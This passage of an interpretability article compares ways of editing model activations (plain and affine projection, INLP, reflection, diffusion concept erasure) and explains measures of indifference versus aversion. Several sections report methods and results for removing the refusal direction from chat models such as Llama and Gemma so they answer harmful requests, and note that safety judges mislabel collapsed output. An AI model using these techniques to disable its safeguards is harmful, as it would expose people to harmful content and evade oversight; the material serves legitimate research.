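where k is the ratio of the old length to the new one. Since k is positive and the same for every token, it can't change which token scores highest. If the model always outputs the highest-scoring token, the edit amounts to adding a bias to the scores. The footprint determines which tokens move up or down, and the cosine determines how far and in which direction they move.

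In Llama 3.1 8B, projecting out the refusal direction lowers the scores of tokens such as "I" and "cannot" on harmful requests and raises those of "Here" and "The". The formula implies that the same edit does the opposite when the cosine is negative. Harmless requests in this model have an average cosine of −0.21, so an edit meant to remove refusal raises the scores of the refusal tokens on the average harmless request. As in the (5, −5) case, projection moves harmless requests towards the harmful average.

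Dang and Ngo tested eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The formula used only activations from the unedited models and correctly predicted the first token of 96.1 per cent of the edited models' replies. They then compared plain projection with an affine projection that had the same direction and strength but used the harmless average as its reference point.

Dang and Ngo report the average cosines for four of the models. Unlike a coefficient, a cosine leaves out the activation's length, but normalisation discards the length at this point anyway, so the cosines can stand in for coefficients here. The effective strengths in the table come from putting these cosines into the formula a/(a − b) and are not Dang and Ngo's own figures. The last three columns give the percentage of 240 harmful requests that received a fluent harmful answer.

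| Model | Harmful cosine | Harmless cosine | Effective strength of plain projection | Unedited | Plain projection | Affine projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | −0.02 | 0.96 | 12 | 52 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | −0.21 | 0.67 | 9 | 34 | 66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.32 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 7 | 10 | 69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 | 0.44 | 2.8 | 2 | 14 | 14 |

Qwen2.5 7B is close to the (10, 0) case. Its harmless average is almost exactly zero, so changing the reference point makes almost no difference.

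Llama 3.2 3B is close to (5, −5). Plain projection stops about halfway, and 86 per cent of the replies still open with a refusal. Moving the reference point to the harmless average raises the proportion of harmful answers from 10 to 69 per cent. Both edits use the same direction, strength and place, so this is good evidence that plain projection failed here because zero was the wrong target. Llama 3.1 8B lies between these two models in its cosines and results. Vu and Nguyen's projection suppressed refusal in Qwen2.5 7B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, which fits this pattern, although they took their directions from other layers.

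Gemma 2 9B resembles the (20, 10) case, but the overshoot is greater because the harmless average is about two-thirds of the harmful one instead of half. Under plain projection, half of the model's replies collapsed into repetition, such as "Here's the truth: Here Here Here", and it did not become unusually compliant. Under the affine edit, 1 per cent of replies collapsed. So in the one model measured in this arrangement, going past the harmless average mostly damaged the replies.

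Dang and Ngo explain the collapse using the ratio of the bias's size to the spread of the model's own scores. When this ratio exceeds 1, the same few tokens score highest at every step. They calculated it for 144 combinations of model, direction and prompt sample. It exceeded 1 in only six, all plain projections on Gemma 2 9B, and these collapsed on about half of the prompts. The other 138 collapsed on an average of 0.6 per cent of prompts. Because only one model crossed the threshold, the threshold's exact value is uncertain.

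Gemma 2 9B's collapse rate rose with the strength of the edit, from 1 per cent at 0.5 to 20 per cent at 0.75, 50 per cent at 1 and 83 per cent at 1.25. The proportion of harmful answers was highest at 0.5, at 21 per cent. Under the formula for effective strength, a strength of about 0.35 would bring the average harmful request to the harmless average, so all four settings overshoot it.

A researcher could easily have mistaken the collapse for a reversal. Dang and Ngo ran two standard safety judges, the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, on 120 collapsed replies. The HarmBench classifier labelled 1.7 per cent of them harmful, while Llama Guard labelled 98.3 per cent harmful, although the two agreed on fluent text. By Llama Guard's labels, projection raised harmful answers from zero to 65 per cent, and a researcher who relied on those labels alone might have concluded that projection had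 made a cautious model dangerous. The figure was 16 per cent when only fluent replies were counted.

Standard multiple-choice tests would not have exposed the problem either. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 0.7 points under any edit, even though plain projection substantially rewrote up to 88 per cent of a model's answers to harmless requests.

### Changing the direction instead

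Dang and Ngo's own method, centered ablation, leaves the reference point at zero and changes the direction. It removes from r the part that points along the average harmless activation and rescales the remainder to length 1. The new direction is at right angles to the harmless average, so the average's coefficient is zero and an ordinary projection is enough. This turns any of the three cases into a version of (10, 0), with the gap multiplied by √(1 − ω²), where ω is the cosine between r and the harmless average. In Llama 3.2 3B, ω is 0.44, so about 90 per cent of the gap remains.

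Both methods keep the average harmless request in place, but they affect individual requests differently:

| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmful answers to harmful requests (%) | Harmless answers substantially rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain projection | 10 | 44 |
| Affine projection | 69 | 72 |
| Centered ablation | 57 | 26 |

Harmless activations vary in how far they extend along their common component. If r overlaps with that component, their coefficients also vary, and an affine projection removes that variation. An edit can therefore use the right reference point for the harmless average and still change most individual answers. These changes don't necessarily make the answers worse. When another model compared the edited and original answers, it picked the originals clearly more often only with the affine edit on Gemma 2 9B.

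The reference point can also move as the model writes. Dang and Ngo calculated it from the last token of each prompt, then checked it on tokens the model generated. For Llama 3.1 8B, the affine edit's average effect on harmful requests was only 3.2 times its effect on harmless text. Recalculating the reference point from generated tokens raised the ratio to 14.8.

The reference point doesn't explain every difference between the edits. In Qwen2.5 3B, affine projection and centered ablation produced nearly equal average cosines, but the rate of harmful answers was 12 points higher with affine projection. Dang and Ngo attribute this difference to something later in the generated text.

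Their proof is also limited to an edit along one direction, after the last layer, in a model that always picks the highest-scoring token. An edit at an earlier layer passes through attention and further processing, and there is no comparable formula for its effect. Most refusal experiments edit earlier layers, so the cosines in the table don't show which of the three cases applies to them.

### What each reference point assumes

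An affine projection onto the harmless average relies on the harmless prompts being neutral on the concept. This is plausible for refusal, because a model that answers a request has not refused it. It is harder to justify for a bias between two groups, because prompts about each group may be biased in different ways. The midpoint between the two groups' averages is then a more natural target. When those averages are 5 and −5, the midpoint is zero, so plain projection reaches it.

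Researchers often test what a part of a network does by replacing its output with a constant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary constant, with no reason to be a neutral state. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes several alternatives, including the average output over the data, the average over altered prompts, and the constant that least harms the model's performance. Replacing a single coefficient with a mean is the same as an affine projection with that mean as c. Replacing a whole activation with a mean also erases everything else the activation contained.

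Treating the average output as neutral assumes that the model works normally at that value and that the average comes from suitable data. If the output averages 20 on harmful prompts and 10 on harmless ones, the overall average is 15 when half of the prompts are harmful, but 11 when only a tenth are. If the outputs form two separate clusters, the average may also fall in a gap between them, where the model has few or no real activations.

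The choice between zero and the mean matters most when average activations are far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from setting individual units to zero with the damage from setting them to their mean. In five model families with average activations close to zero, the two sets of results correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose average activations often differ clearly from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

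However, the mean isn't always the safer choice. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image-recognition networks, setting features to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean.

Reflection about the midpoint uses c = (a + b)/2 and λ = 2, which turns the coefficient r·x into a + b − r·x. This swaps the two averages wherever they lie. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) subtracts the midpoint from each coefficient and divides by half the gap, which puts the averages at +1 and −1. All three cases look the same on that scale, and the reflection changes the sign of the coefficient.

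This assumes that the midpoint separates the two groups and that the researcher wants to swap them. Someone trying to stop a model from refusing harmful requests would usually not want it to start refusing harmless ones.

In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) show this side effect in an image generator. They used reflection to turn horses into motorcycles and scored the images from 0 to 100 for how well they matched each word. The edit worked on requests for horses, raising the motorcycle score from 49 to 70. But on requests for motorcycles, the motorcycle score fell from 71 to 53 and the horse score rose from 52 to 68. Measuring the reflection from the average of the data, a better reference point, did not prevent this swap. Their method, which maps horses to motorcycles without requiring the reverse, left requests for motorcycles almost unchanged.

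They also prove that plain projection is the smallest change that removes every linear trace of a concept, and plain reflection the smallest that reverses it, if the data have an average of zero, vary equally in all directions and have no correlations between directions. Otherwise, the best edit is an affine one that is measured from the average of the data and accounts for the correlations. For erasure, this edit still moves activations along the difference between the group averages, but *LEACE* (2023) showed that it is usually not a perpendicular projection. The activations land on a tilted surface that preserves more of their other variation.

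Removing a feature's linear trace with the smallest possible change is not necessarily the best way to control behaviour. LEACE does this, and Marshall and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments in place of their simpler affine projection. It did not make control of refusal more consistent, and in many cases made it worse.

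## Experiments that compare removing a concept with reversing it

Removing a concept and reversing it are easier to tell apart in grammar than in refusal, because a refusal score has no midpoint that corresponds to guessing. An English verb agrees with its subject in number, as in "the author is" and "the authors are". After removal, a model would have no information about the subject's number and would have to guess, so it should choose the correct verb about half the time. After reversal, it would treat singular subjects as plural and plural ones as singular, so it should almost always choose the wrong verb.

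The grammar experiments used BERT, a Google model that fills in a masked word from the text on both sides of it instead of predicting the next word. The standard version has 12 layers, and each activation has 768 numbers.

### Iterative nullspace projection

The directions in these experiments come from iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that researchers first used to remove gender bias from representations. Where a difference in means gives one direction, INLP trains a series of classifiers and takes one direction from each:

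1. Train a linear classifier to tell two classes of activation apart. Its weights form a vector, and scaling this vector to length 1 gives a direction.
2. Project that direction out of every activation in the training data, so that the classifier has nothing left to use.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains. If it still does better than chance, its weights give another direction, at right angles to the one before.
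4. Continue until no classifier succeeds, or until there are as many directions as the researcher wants.

Together the directions span a subspace. The nullspace in the method's name is the set of all vectors at right angles to that subspace. Projection keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the nullspace.

The earlier two-dimensional example, with group averages of (5, 4) and (1, 1), shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose that individual activations vary widely in their second number and hardly at all in their first. A classifier would then rely mostly on the first number, so its direction would be close to (1, 0). Projecting out (1, 0) leaves averages of (0, 4) and (0, 1), which are still 3 apart, and the next classifier can use the direction (0, 1). After that second round, every activation is (0, 0). Projecting out the difference-in-means direction, (0.8, 0.6), would have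 made the two averages equal in one round.

INLP can therefore remove more of an activation than is needed to close the gap between the averages. In BERT, 768 rounds would remove every direction in the activation space. Stopping early keeps the edit selective but may leave some of the concept behind.

Projecting out INLP's directions one after another can't reverse a component, because the directions are at right angles to each other. Such a reversal can happen when the directions overlap.

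### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, used INLP to change the value of a feature instead of removing it. In the sentence "The skater the officers love is happy", the relative clause "the officers love" describes the skater. The verb "is" stands outside the clause, so it agrees with "skater", not the nearer noun "officers". If BERT follows this rule, an edit that marks the masked verb as inside the clause should make BERT favour "are".

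To find the directions, they trained classifiers to tell words inside a relative clause from words outside one. The training sentences were all in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form in the singular and the plural, so the classifiers were unlikely to learn grammatical number by accident. The same words also appeared in both classes. For example, "the book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and outside one in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". The two classes therefore differed in far fewer unrelated ways than harmful and harmless requests usually do.

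Ravfogel and colleagues kept eight directions. For each direction w, they replaced the coefficient w·x with one of two values and left the rest of the activation alone:

- α|w·x| for the positive counterfactual, which marks the word as inside a clause
- −α|w·x| for the negative counterfactual, which marks it as outside

The two versions are mirror images of each other within the subspace, whatever the word's original position. Setting α to 0 would project out the subspace, and setting it to 1 would reflect only the coefficients with the wrong sign. The experiments used α = 4, which quadrupled the magnitude of every coefficient and flipped those with the wrong sign. This corresponds to λ = −3 for coefficients that already had the intended sign and λ = 5 for those that did not.

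They applied the edit to the masked verb at one layer at a time and measured the probability of error, which is the wrong verb's share of the total probability given to "is" and "are". In sentences whose two nouns differed in number, this was 8 per cent before the edit. The positive counterfactual raised it by up to 14 percentage points, while the negative one lowered it by at most 2 points, a change too small to distinguish from noise. BERT had little room to improve, because it already preferred the right verb in 95 per cent of these sentences. Among the sentences it originally got wrong, the negative counterfactual lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points.

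Opposite edits moved the model in opposite directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses the feature. But even the strongest edit fell far short of a reversal, leaving the average probability of error at around 22 per cent. BERT must therefore also have been using information that the edit did not change.

The controls make it unlikely that the effect was just general disruption. Results did not change significantly for sentences without a relative clause, or for those whose two nouns had the same number. Editing random eight-dimensional subspaces sometimes changed the results slightly, but not in the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one kind of relative clause also had a weaker effect on other kinds.

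Classifiers could detect whether a word was inside a relative clause at every layer of BERT, but the edits had the predicted effect only at the middle layers. Ravfogel and colleagues add that a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because later layers are not linear and may transform the edited activation in ways that hide the feature's role.

### Reversing the number of a subject

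Hao and Linzen (2023) report a much more complete reversal in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*. They used INLP to find a subspace that separates singular from plural subjects, then subtracted the component in that subspace with an adjustable strength λ, as in the formula x′ = x − λPx. They predicted that a strength of 1 would erase the subject's number and that a strength of 2 or more would reverse it. They also decided in advance that accuracy near 50 per cent would mean the number was gone, and that only accuracy near zero would show that the model had the opposite number.

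The test sentences had a relative clause between the subject and a masked "is" or "are". Hao and Linzen tried strengths of 2, 3 and 5 with two, four or eight directions. Higher strengths and more directions gave larger effects but the same overall pattern, so they focused on a strength of 5 with eight directions. That setting multiplies every coefficient in the subspace by −4, the same factor that Ravfogel and colleagues used to move a word across the boundary. Since the lowest strength was 2, the experiment tested only the prediction about reversal, not the one about erasure.

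| Edit | Correct verbs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7 |
| Every word, layer 8 | 15.4 |
| Subject only, layer 8 | 57.5 |
| Layer 12, using directions found at the masked verb | 7.6 |

When the edit covered every word at layer 8, BERT chose the wrong verb in 84.6 per cent of sentences. Guessing would be wrong in about half of them, so the edit must have supplied the opposite grammatical number, not just deleted the correct one.

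The figure of 57.5 per cent probably reflects a mixture of sentences in which the edit reversed the subject's number and sentences in which it changed nothing, rather than erasure. Some of the sentences contain a second clue to the subject's number. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" shows that "author" is singular, whereas "The author that the teachers admire is happy" has no such clue. Hao and Linzen found that editing the subject alone at the early layers brought accuracy close to zero in sentences without the clue and had no effect in sentences with it. Averaging the two kinds can give a figure near 50 per cent even if the edit erased the number in none of them. The same could happen with refusal, where a model that refuses half of its requests after an edit could be consistently refusing some and consistently answering the others.

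The results also depend on where the information is at each layer. At layers 10 to 12, directions found at the subject had no effect, but directions found at the masked verb did, which suggests that information about grammatical number had moved to the verb by the end of the network. If Hao and Linzen had tried only the subject's directions at those layers, they might have concluded that BERT did not use a linear encoding. They stress that their method cannot prove that a model lacks one.

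To check for side effects, they edited words other than nouns and verbs along the number subspace, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. The same edit in random eight-dimensional subspaces multiplied perplexity by 52.8 on average. The number subspace may avoid this damage because words without number have coefficients close to zero there, so multiplying those coefficients by −4 would change very little.

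Another 25 versions of BERT, each trained from a different random starting point, gave similar results, so the reversal was not an accident of one training run. However, all the test sentences came from a narrow template, and ordinary text offers other clues to the right verb.

Accuracy as low as 7.6 per cent also suggests that zero lies between the coefficients for singular and plural subjects in BERT, which gives reflection a clear meaning in this case. For accuracy to fall that far, the edit has to turn singular subjects plural and plural subjects singular. Multiplying by −4 can do both only if the two classes start on opposite sides of zero. If both had positive coefficients, the edit would make both negative, BERT would presumably treat them alike, and accuracy would be closer to 50 per cent.

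### Removing and reversing refusal

Rocchetti and Ferrara made the same comparison for refusal, testing five chat models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts each. Two of their four edits used a difference-in-means direction, either shifting activations by a fixed vector or projecting the direction out. The other two used the subspace that INLP finds when its classifiers separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. One projected the subspace out (λ = 1), and the other, which they call counterfactual flipping, reflected it (λ = 2). Unlike the edits in BERT, this reflection is exact, so it reverses the activations' component in the subspace without enlarging it.

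The table gives the change in the proportion of harmful prompts that each model did not refuse, compared with the unedited model.

| Model | Projection of the subspace | Reflection of the subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +0.70 | +0.90 |
| Qwen | +0.10 | −0.13 |
| Yi | +0.55 | +0.60 |
| Llama 2 | +0.01 | +0.70 |
| Llama 3 | +0.34 | +0.96 |

Projection and reflection differ most in the two Llama models. Projection barely changed how often Llama 2 refused, while reflection made it refuse 70 fewer of the 100 harmful prompts. In Llama 3, reflection ended nearly all refusal. In Yi, the two edits differ by only five prompts, too few to mean much in a sample of 100. Qwen, by contrast, refused harmful prompts more often after reflection than it did unedited.

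Reflection also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by between 0.10 and 0.40. It therefore made the models refuse some requests they used to answer, even though someone might choose it as a stronger way to remove refusal. This is a full reversal, because refusal fell on harmful prompts and rose on harmless ones, though the rise was much smaller than the fall.

On the same models, projecting out the difference-in-means direction suppressed refusal about as well as reflecting the INLP subspace, while projecting out the INLP subspace was consistently weaker. The choice of direction therefore mattered as much as the choice between projecting and reflecting.

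The size of the subspace mattered too. When Rocchetti and Ferrara edited only its leading directions, they still suppressed most of the refusal, and perplexity stayed close to that of the unedited models. The remaining directions therefore contributed little to refusal, and editing them seems to have caused much of the damage.

### How much of the effect is damage

A rise in non-refusal can come from a broken model as well as a compliant one, because a model that produces nonsense does not refuse. *Removing refusal in LLMs* (Rocchetti, 2026), an earlier account of the project, covers five models from the same families, with between 1.8 and 8 billion parameters. Reflection made Gemma repeat itself and sharply raised perplexity in both Gemma and Qwen. Gemma's safety score after reflection looked good only because the repeated text contained nothing harmful. If the later experiments had the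 same problem, some of Gemma's +0.90 comes from damage rather than compliance.

Rocchetti had expected reflection to suppress refusal more than projection, reasoning that projection only removes harmfulness while reflection produces harmlessness. In those preliminary results, reflection worked in some models but not consistently, and she wrote that the expectation "was not confirmed". Three months later, her paper with Ferrara found that reflection outperformed projection in four of the five models. Which edit works better evidently depends on details of the set-up, and Rocchetti describes INLP as sensitive to its settings, including the number of classifiers.

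She also points out that editing a model in several places changes what the later edits act on. This matters less for projection, because a component that is already zero stays zero until a layer adds to it. It could be a serious problem for reflection, because a contribution that is reflected twice returns to its original sign. This might partly explain why reflection failed in Qwen, although neither account tests the idea.

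Editing the models also made the measures of refusal less reliable. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that disagreement between the measures grew from 7.2 per cent to about 42 per cent. Rocchetti's earlier account shows how this can happen. Like Arditi and colleagues, Rocchetti counted refusals by stock phrases and used a separate classifier, here Llama Guard 2, to judge whether replies were unsafe. In several models, projecting out the INLP subspace removed the phrases, but the replies were unsafe less often than after projecting out the difference in means. With disagreement above 40 per cent, a gap of 0.20 between two edits, as in Gemma, could look quite different under another measure, though the gap of 0.69 in Llama 2 is harder to dismiss.

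Lai (March 2026) also compared the two edits on a Gemma model and noticed more intermittent errors after reflection than after projection. Lai made this observation informally, without a benchmark, so it adds only a little to Rocchetti's finding about Gemma.

### Absence, opposite, or two sides of zero

Projection moved the activations to a region between the two clusters, while reflection moved them into the opposite cluster. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest from this that the models encode the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. On this reading, the model represents a harmful prompt after projection as neither harmful nor harmless, and behaves differently than it does on an ordinary harmless prompt. They present the idea as a question for further work, and they describe the comparison as preliminary in the paper's title.

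A simpler explanation for the geometry is where the clusters lie relative to zero. Projection sets every coefficient in the subspace to zero, so if the projected points lie between the two clusters, zero does too, as in the (5, −5) case. Reflection then moves each cluster to the other side of zero, and if the clusters are about equally far from zero, each lands roughly where the other was. This would happen whether or not the model had a separate way of encoding absence.

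This account also helps explain the difference between the two kinds of projection. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, usually adds a constant, and classifies by the sign of the result. Without the constant, it can separate the classes only along a direction on which they have opposite signs. Along a difference in means, both classes can have the same sign. In the two-dimensional example, the averages (5, 4) and (1, 1) have coefficients of 6.4 and 1.4 along the difference in means, but about 0.13 and −0.13 along the direction (0.64, −0.77). The method used to find a direction can therefore affect whether the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero.

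Suppose, then, that the average coefficients are 10 and 0 along the difference in means, but 5 and −5 along a direction from INLP:

| Edit | Harmful average before | Harmful average after | Share of the distance to the harmless average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, difference in means | 10 | 0 | All |
| Projection, INLP | 5 | 0 | Half |
| Reflection, INLP | 5 | −5 | All |

These invented numbers reproduce the ranking that Rocchetti and Ferrara found, without assuming that the model has a special state for a concept's absence. Projecting along the difference in means and reflecting the INLP subspace are about equally effective because both move harmful prompts to the harmless average, while projecting out the INLP subspace moves them only halfway.

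Rocchetti's earlier finding that the first INLP direction closely approximates the difference in means seems to count against this, since the coefficients along the two directions might be expected to be similar. But a tilt of a few degrees can be enough to change the sign of the average coefficient. Comparing the average coefficients along both directions in the same models would settle the question.

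The harmless prompts are a bigger problem for the plainer explanation. In its simplest form, the explanation is that a model refuses a prompt when the prompt's coefficient is above some threshold. If the averages are again 5 for harmful prompts and −5 for harmless ones, projection moves a typical harmful prompt to 0 and reflection moves it to −5. With a threshold of 2, either edit ends the refusal, which resembles Gemma. With a threshold of −2, only reflection does, which resembles Llama 2, where projection made almost no difference.

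However, the same threshold would apply to harmless prompts. In a model like Llama 2, reflection would move them from −5 to 5, well above the threshold of −2, so the model should refuse nearly all of them. But refusals of harmless prompts increased by at most 0.40. Projection should also make the model refuse harmless prompts, since it would raise them to 0, where it leaves the harmful prompts that Llama 2 still refuses.

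A single threshold on a single coefficient therefore can't fully explain the results. Unequal distances from zero could explain part of the shortfall. With averages of 8 for harmful prompts and −3 for harmless ones, reflection would take harmful prompts to −8, well past the harmless average, but harmless ones only to 3, little more than halfway to the harmful average. This would explain the shortfall if the threshold were 4, for example, but not for Llama 2, whose threshold appears to be below zero. More likely, the models can still distinguish the two kinds of request through something outside the edited subspace. INLP removes what linear classifiers can find in its training activations, but a request for help with a crime still contains the same words after the edit. Later layers could use other tokens, or a pattern that no linear classifier detects.

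This also weakens Rocchetti and Ferrara's interpretation that projected activations show how a model represents the absence of a concept. If Llama 2 continues to refuse harmful prompts after projection and to answer most harmless ones after reflection, it probably still has information about harmfulness, so the concept is not really absent from the projected state. Hao and Linzen encountered the same problem when they edited only the subject of a sentence that contained a second clue to the subject's number.

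Siu and colleagues provide some evidence about what zero means along the refusal direction, although they studied different models. The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process tokens separately, generally wrote towards the refusal direction almost as much on harmless prompts as on harmful ones. Several attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, did so mainly on harmful prompts. Siu and colleagues suggest that the MLPs supply a constant push towards refusal, which attention adjusts according to the content of the request.

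If so, the average for harmless prompts depends on how far attention offsets a constant push, and it could be positive or negative. Their measurements compare the directions of the contributions but not their sizes, so they don't show where the total falls. They do give a reason to doubt that zero is a distinct state for these models. Projection applied throughout a model would delete both the constant push and the part that responds to harm, a condition that ordinary harmless prompts never produce.

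Applying an affine projection onto the harmless average to the same INLP subspace in the same models could separate the two readings. It would move harmful prompts all the way to the harmless average without reversing anything. If it suppressed refusal as well as reflection did, plain projection would be weak because it stops too early, and there would be no need to suppose that models encode absence in a special way. If the models still refused harmful prompts much more often than after reflection, stopping too early could not be the explanation. Rocchetti and Ferrara did not include this edit among their four. The closest evidence is Dang and Ngo's result for Llama 3.2 3B, where moving the reference point made projection far more effective without reflection. Their edit used a difference in means and acted only after the last layer, so the result favours the explanation that plain projection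 stops too early but does not establish it for INLP.

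## How to tell indifference from aversion after a concept is erased

To decide whether an edited model has lost a bias or gained the opposite one, a researcher needs a baseline for how the model would behave if the concept made no difference. In the grammar experiments, this is the 50 per cent accuracy that guessing gives, but most concepts have no such obvious midpoint.

Indifference and aversion can describe a model's behavior relative to a baseline, regardless of what happened to its activations. A model is indifferent to a concept if it chooses or produces that concept about as often as the baseline does, and averse if it does so clearly less often. Damage is a change that extends beyond the concept, such as incoherent replies or failure at unrelated tasks. An edit can cause damage along with either indifference or aversion.

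### A worked example

Suppose a language model has to choose one of ten cities for a holiday and picks Lisbon 60 per cent of the time. A researcher edits the model to remove this preference, then runs 200 trials, shuffling the list each time so that the order of the cities doesn't favour any of them.

Before the edit, the model would pick Lisbon in about 120 of 200 trials. If the edited model is indifferent, each city has a 10 per cent chance, so it should pick Lisbon about 20 times. The count would fall between 12 and 28 in about 95 per cent of such experiments.

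Now suppose that the model picks Lisbon only twice. The probability that an indifferent model would pick it two times or fewer is the sum of the probabilities of zero, one and two picks:

0.9²⁰⁰ + 200 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹⁹ + 19,900 × 0.1² × 0.9¹⁹⁸ ≈ 0.00000019

That is about twice in ten million, so the model is avoiding Lisbon. A researcher who checked only whether the preference was gone would accept both results, since 20 and 2 are both far below 120. If the researcher treated lower numbers as better, they would rate the averse model above the other one.

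An indifferent model has a 12 per cent chance of never picking Lisbon in 20 trials, so zero picks would be very weak evidence of aversion. That chance falls below 5 per cent only with at least 29 trials.

Damage to the model can look like aversion. Suppose 150 of the 200 replies are nonsense and Lisbon gets two of the other 50. An indifferent model would pick Lisbon about five times in 50 on average, but two times or fewer in 11 per cent of experiments, so these two picks are no longer good evidence of avoidance. The researcher therefore has to count unusable replies separately. It also helps to check whether the other nine cities keep roughly the same shares relative to each other, as they should if the edit affected only the model's attitude to Lisbon.

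### Choosing the baseline

The 10 per cent chance baseline assumes that the model has no other reason to prefer one city to another. That is reasonable for a choice between "is" and "are" in balanced sentences, but less so for cities. Perhaps a model without the bias would pick Lisbon only 3 per cent of the time, because the other nine cities are more popular destinations. It would then pick Lisbon about six times in 200, and twice or fewer in 6 per cent of experiments. Two picks would therefore be only weak evidence of aversion, though they were overwhelming evidence under the 10 per cent baseline.

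A more realistic baseline is a model that never learned the concept. For image generators, *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) treats a model trained from scratch on the same data, with the unwanted concept left out, as the ideal reference. The paper also points out that common erasure methods do not specify which outputs should replace the concept. The drawback of this baseline is that it requires training a second model.

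Using the original model on neutral prompts as the baseline takes much less work. Affine edits do this when they take the average harmless activation as their reference point. But a neutral prompt may already bring out the bias. For example, the request for a holiday destination doesn't mention Lisbon, but the model picks it 60 per cent of the time.

The same behaviour can count as aversion under one of these baselines and indifference under another. Suppose an image generator sometimes includes churches in pictures of villages, but never does after an edit to erase churches. The edited model is averse to churches compared with the original model on the same prompt, but indifferent compared with a model never trained on churches, because that model would not draw any either. A model never trained on the concept is the natural baseline when the goal is to remove a copyrighted character, but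 it would be the wrong one when the goal is to reduce an excess of churches to an ordinary number.

Whichever baseline a researcher chooses, it helps to compare all of the model's outputs with it, not only the rate of the erased concept. George and colleagues use a distance that checks how probable each model's outputs are under the other model, and that is zero only if the two distributions match. For a choice among fixed options, with probabilities pᵢ in one model and qᵢ in the other, it becomes

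D = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Against a baseline of 10 per cent for every city, the unedited model has a distance of 1.30 if it divides its non-Lisbon picks equally among the other cities. A model that picks Lisbon 1 per cent of the time and each other city 11 per cent has a distance of 0.22, and an indifferent model has a distance of zero. Aversion therefore counts as an error under this measure, whereas a simple count of Lisbon picks would score it better than indifference.

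### A training target that reverses a concept

Image generators provide the clearest case, because one widely used erasure method has a reversal built into its training target. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly predicting which part of the picture is noise and removing some of it. At each step it can make one prediction using the user's prompt, giving p, and another using an empty prompt, giving the unconditional prediction u. The offset p − u is the prompt's contribution, which generators normally amplify by using u + α(p − u) with α greater than 1.

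Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which retrains part of the openly available generator Stable Diffusion. When the prompt names the unwanted concept, the new model should predict

p′ = u − η(p − u)

where η (eta) sets the strength. Rearranging this gives

p′ = p − (1 + η)(p − u)

This has the same form as an affine edit, with u as the reference point and a strength of λ = 1 + η. Setting η to 0 would make it a projection, and the concept's name would then have the same effect as an empty prompt. The default, η = 1, makes it an exact reflection. The arithmetic is the same even though the offset's direction changes with the prompt and the partly finished image.

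If the unconditional prediction u has not changed, putting the reflected prediction into the guidance formula gives u − α(p − u), so the generator now pushes the image away from the concept as hard as it used to push towards it.

Gandikota and colleagues also express the target in terms of probabilities. The new probability of an image should be proportional to its original unconditional probability divided by P(c|x)^η, where P(c|x) is the probability that image x shows concept c. If one image has a 90 per cent chance of showing the concept and another has a 1 per cent chance, then with η = 1 the first becomes 90 times less likely relative to the second than it was under an empty prompt. An indifferent model would not change their relative probabilities, so the target of this erasure is aversion.

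Raising η beyond 1 removed somewhat more of the concept and did much more damage. Gandikota and colleagues measured this by erasing nudity and then testing images of ten unrelated kinds of object:

| η | Equivalent λ | Reduction in nudity (%) | Fall in recognition accuracy for objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 83 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 88 | 14 |
| 10 | 11 | 92 | 34 |

An edit designed to produce aversion may not do so, and its results are hard to interpret without a baseline. On 4,703 test prompts, many of which do not mention nudity, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts and the edited model produced 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered explicit images out of its training data, produced 417 and is a rough stand-in for a model never trained on nudity. The edited model produced only about a third as many such images as Stable Diffusion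 2.0, which suggests aversion but is not conclusive, because the filter evidently missed some images and a separately trained model may differ in other ways.

Gandikota and colleagues also asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that an image was by the same artist as five real works. The unedited generator's imitations averaged 3.21, and genuine works by a similar artist averaged 3.16. After ESD erased the artist's style, the generator's images averaged 1.12. An indifferent generator would ignore the artist's name and produce generic art, so telling indifference from aversion requires comparing the 1.12 with ratings of generic art, not of a similar artist's work.

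The usual test for object erasure prompts the model for the erased object and measures how often a classifier recognizes it in the images, which cannot distinguish aversion from indifference. When Gandikota and colleagues erased French horns, the recognition rate for the prompt "an image of a French horn" fell from 99.6 to 0.4 per cent. A generator unaffected by the words "French horn" would almost never draw one, so an indifferent model and an averse one would both score close to zero. Refusal scores have the same limitation. Detecting aversion requires prompts that don't ask for the concept but for which the baseline produces it fairly often, such as a request for an orchestra.

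### Whether the model still has the concept

The model may also still be able to produce a concept that is missing from its output. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a generator given a meaningless string of letters still produces a coherent picture. So if an edited model responds to "dog" with a coherent picture of something else, it may have lost its knowledge of dogs, or it may only have lost the link between the word and that knowledge.

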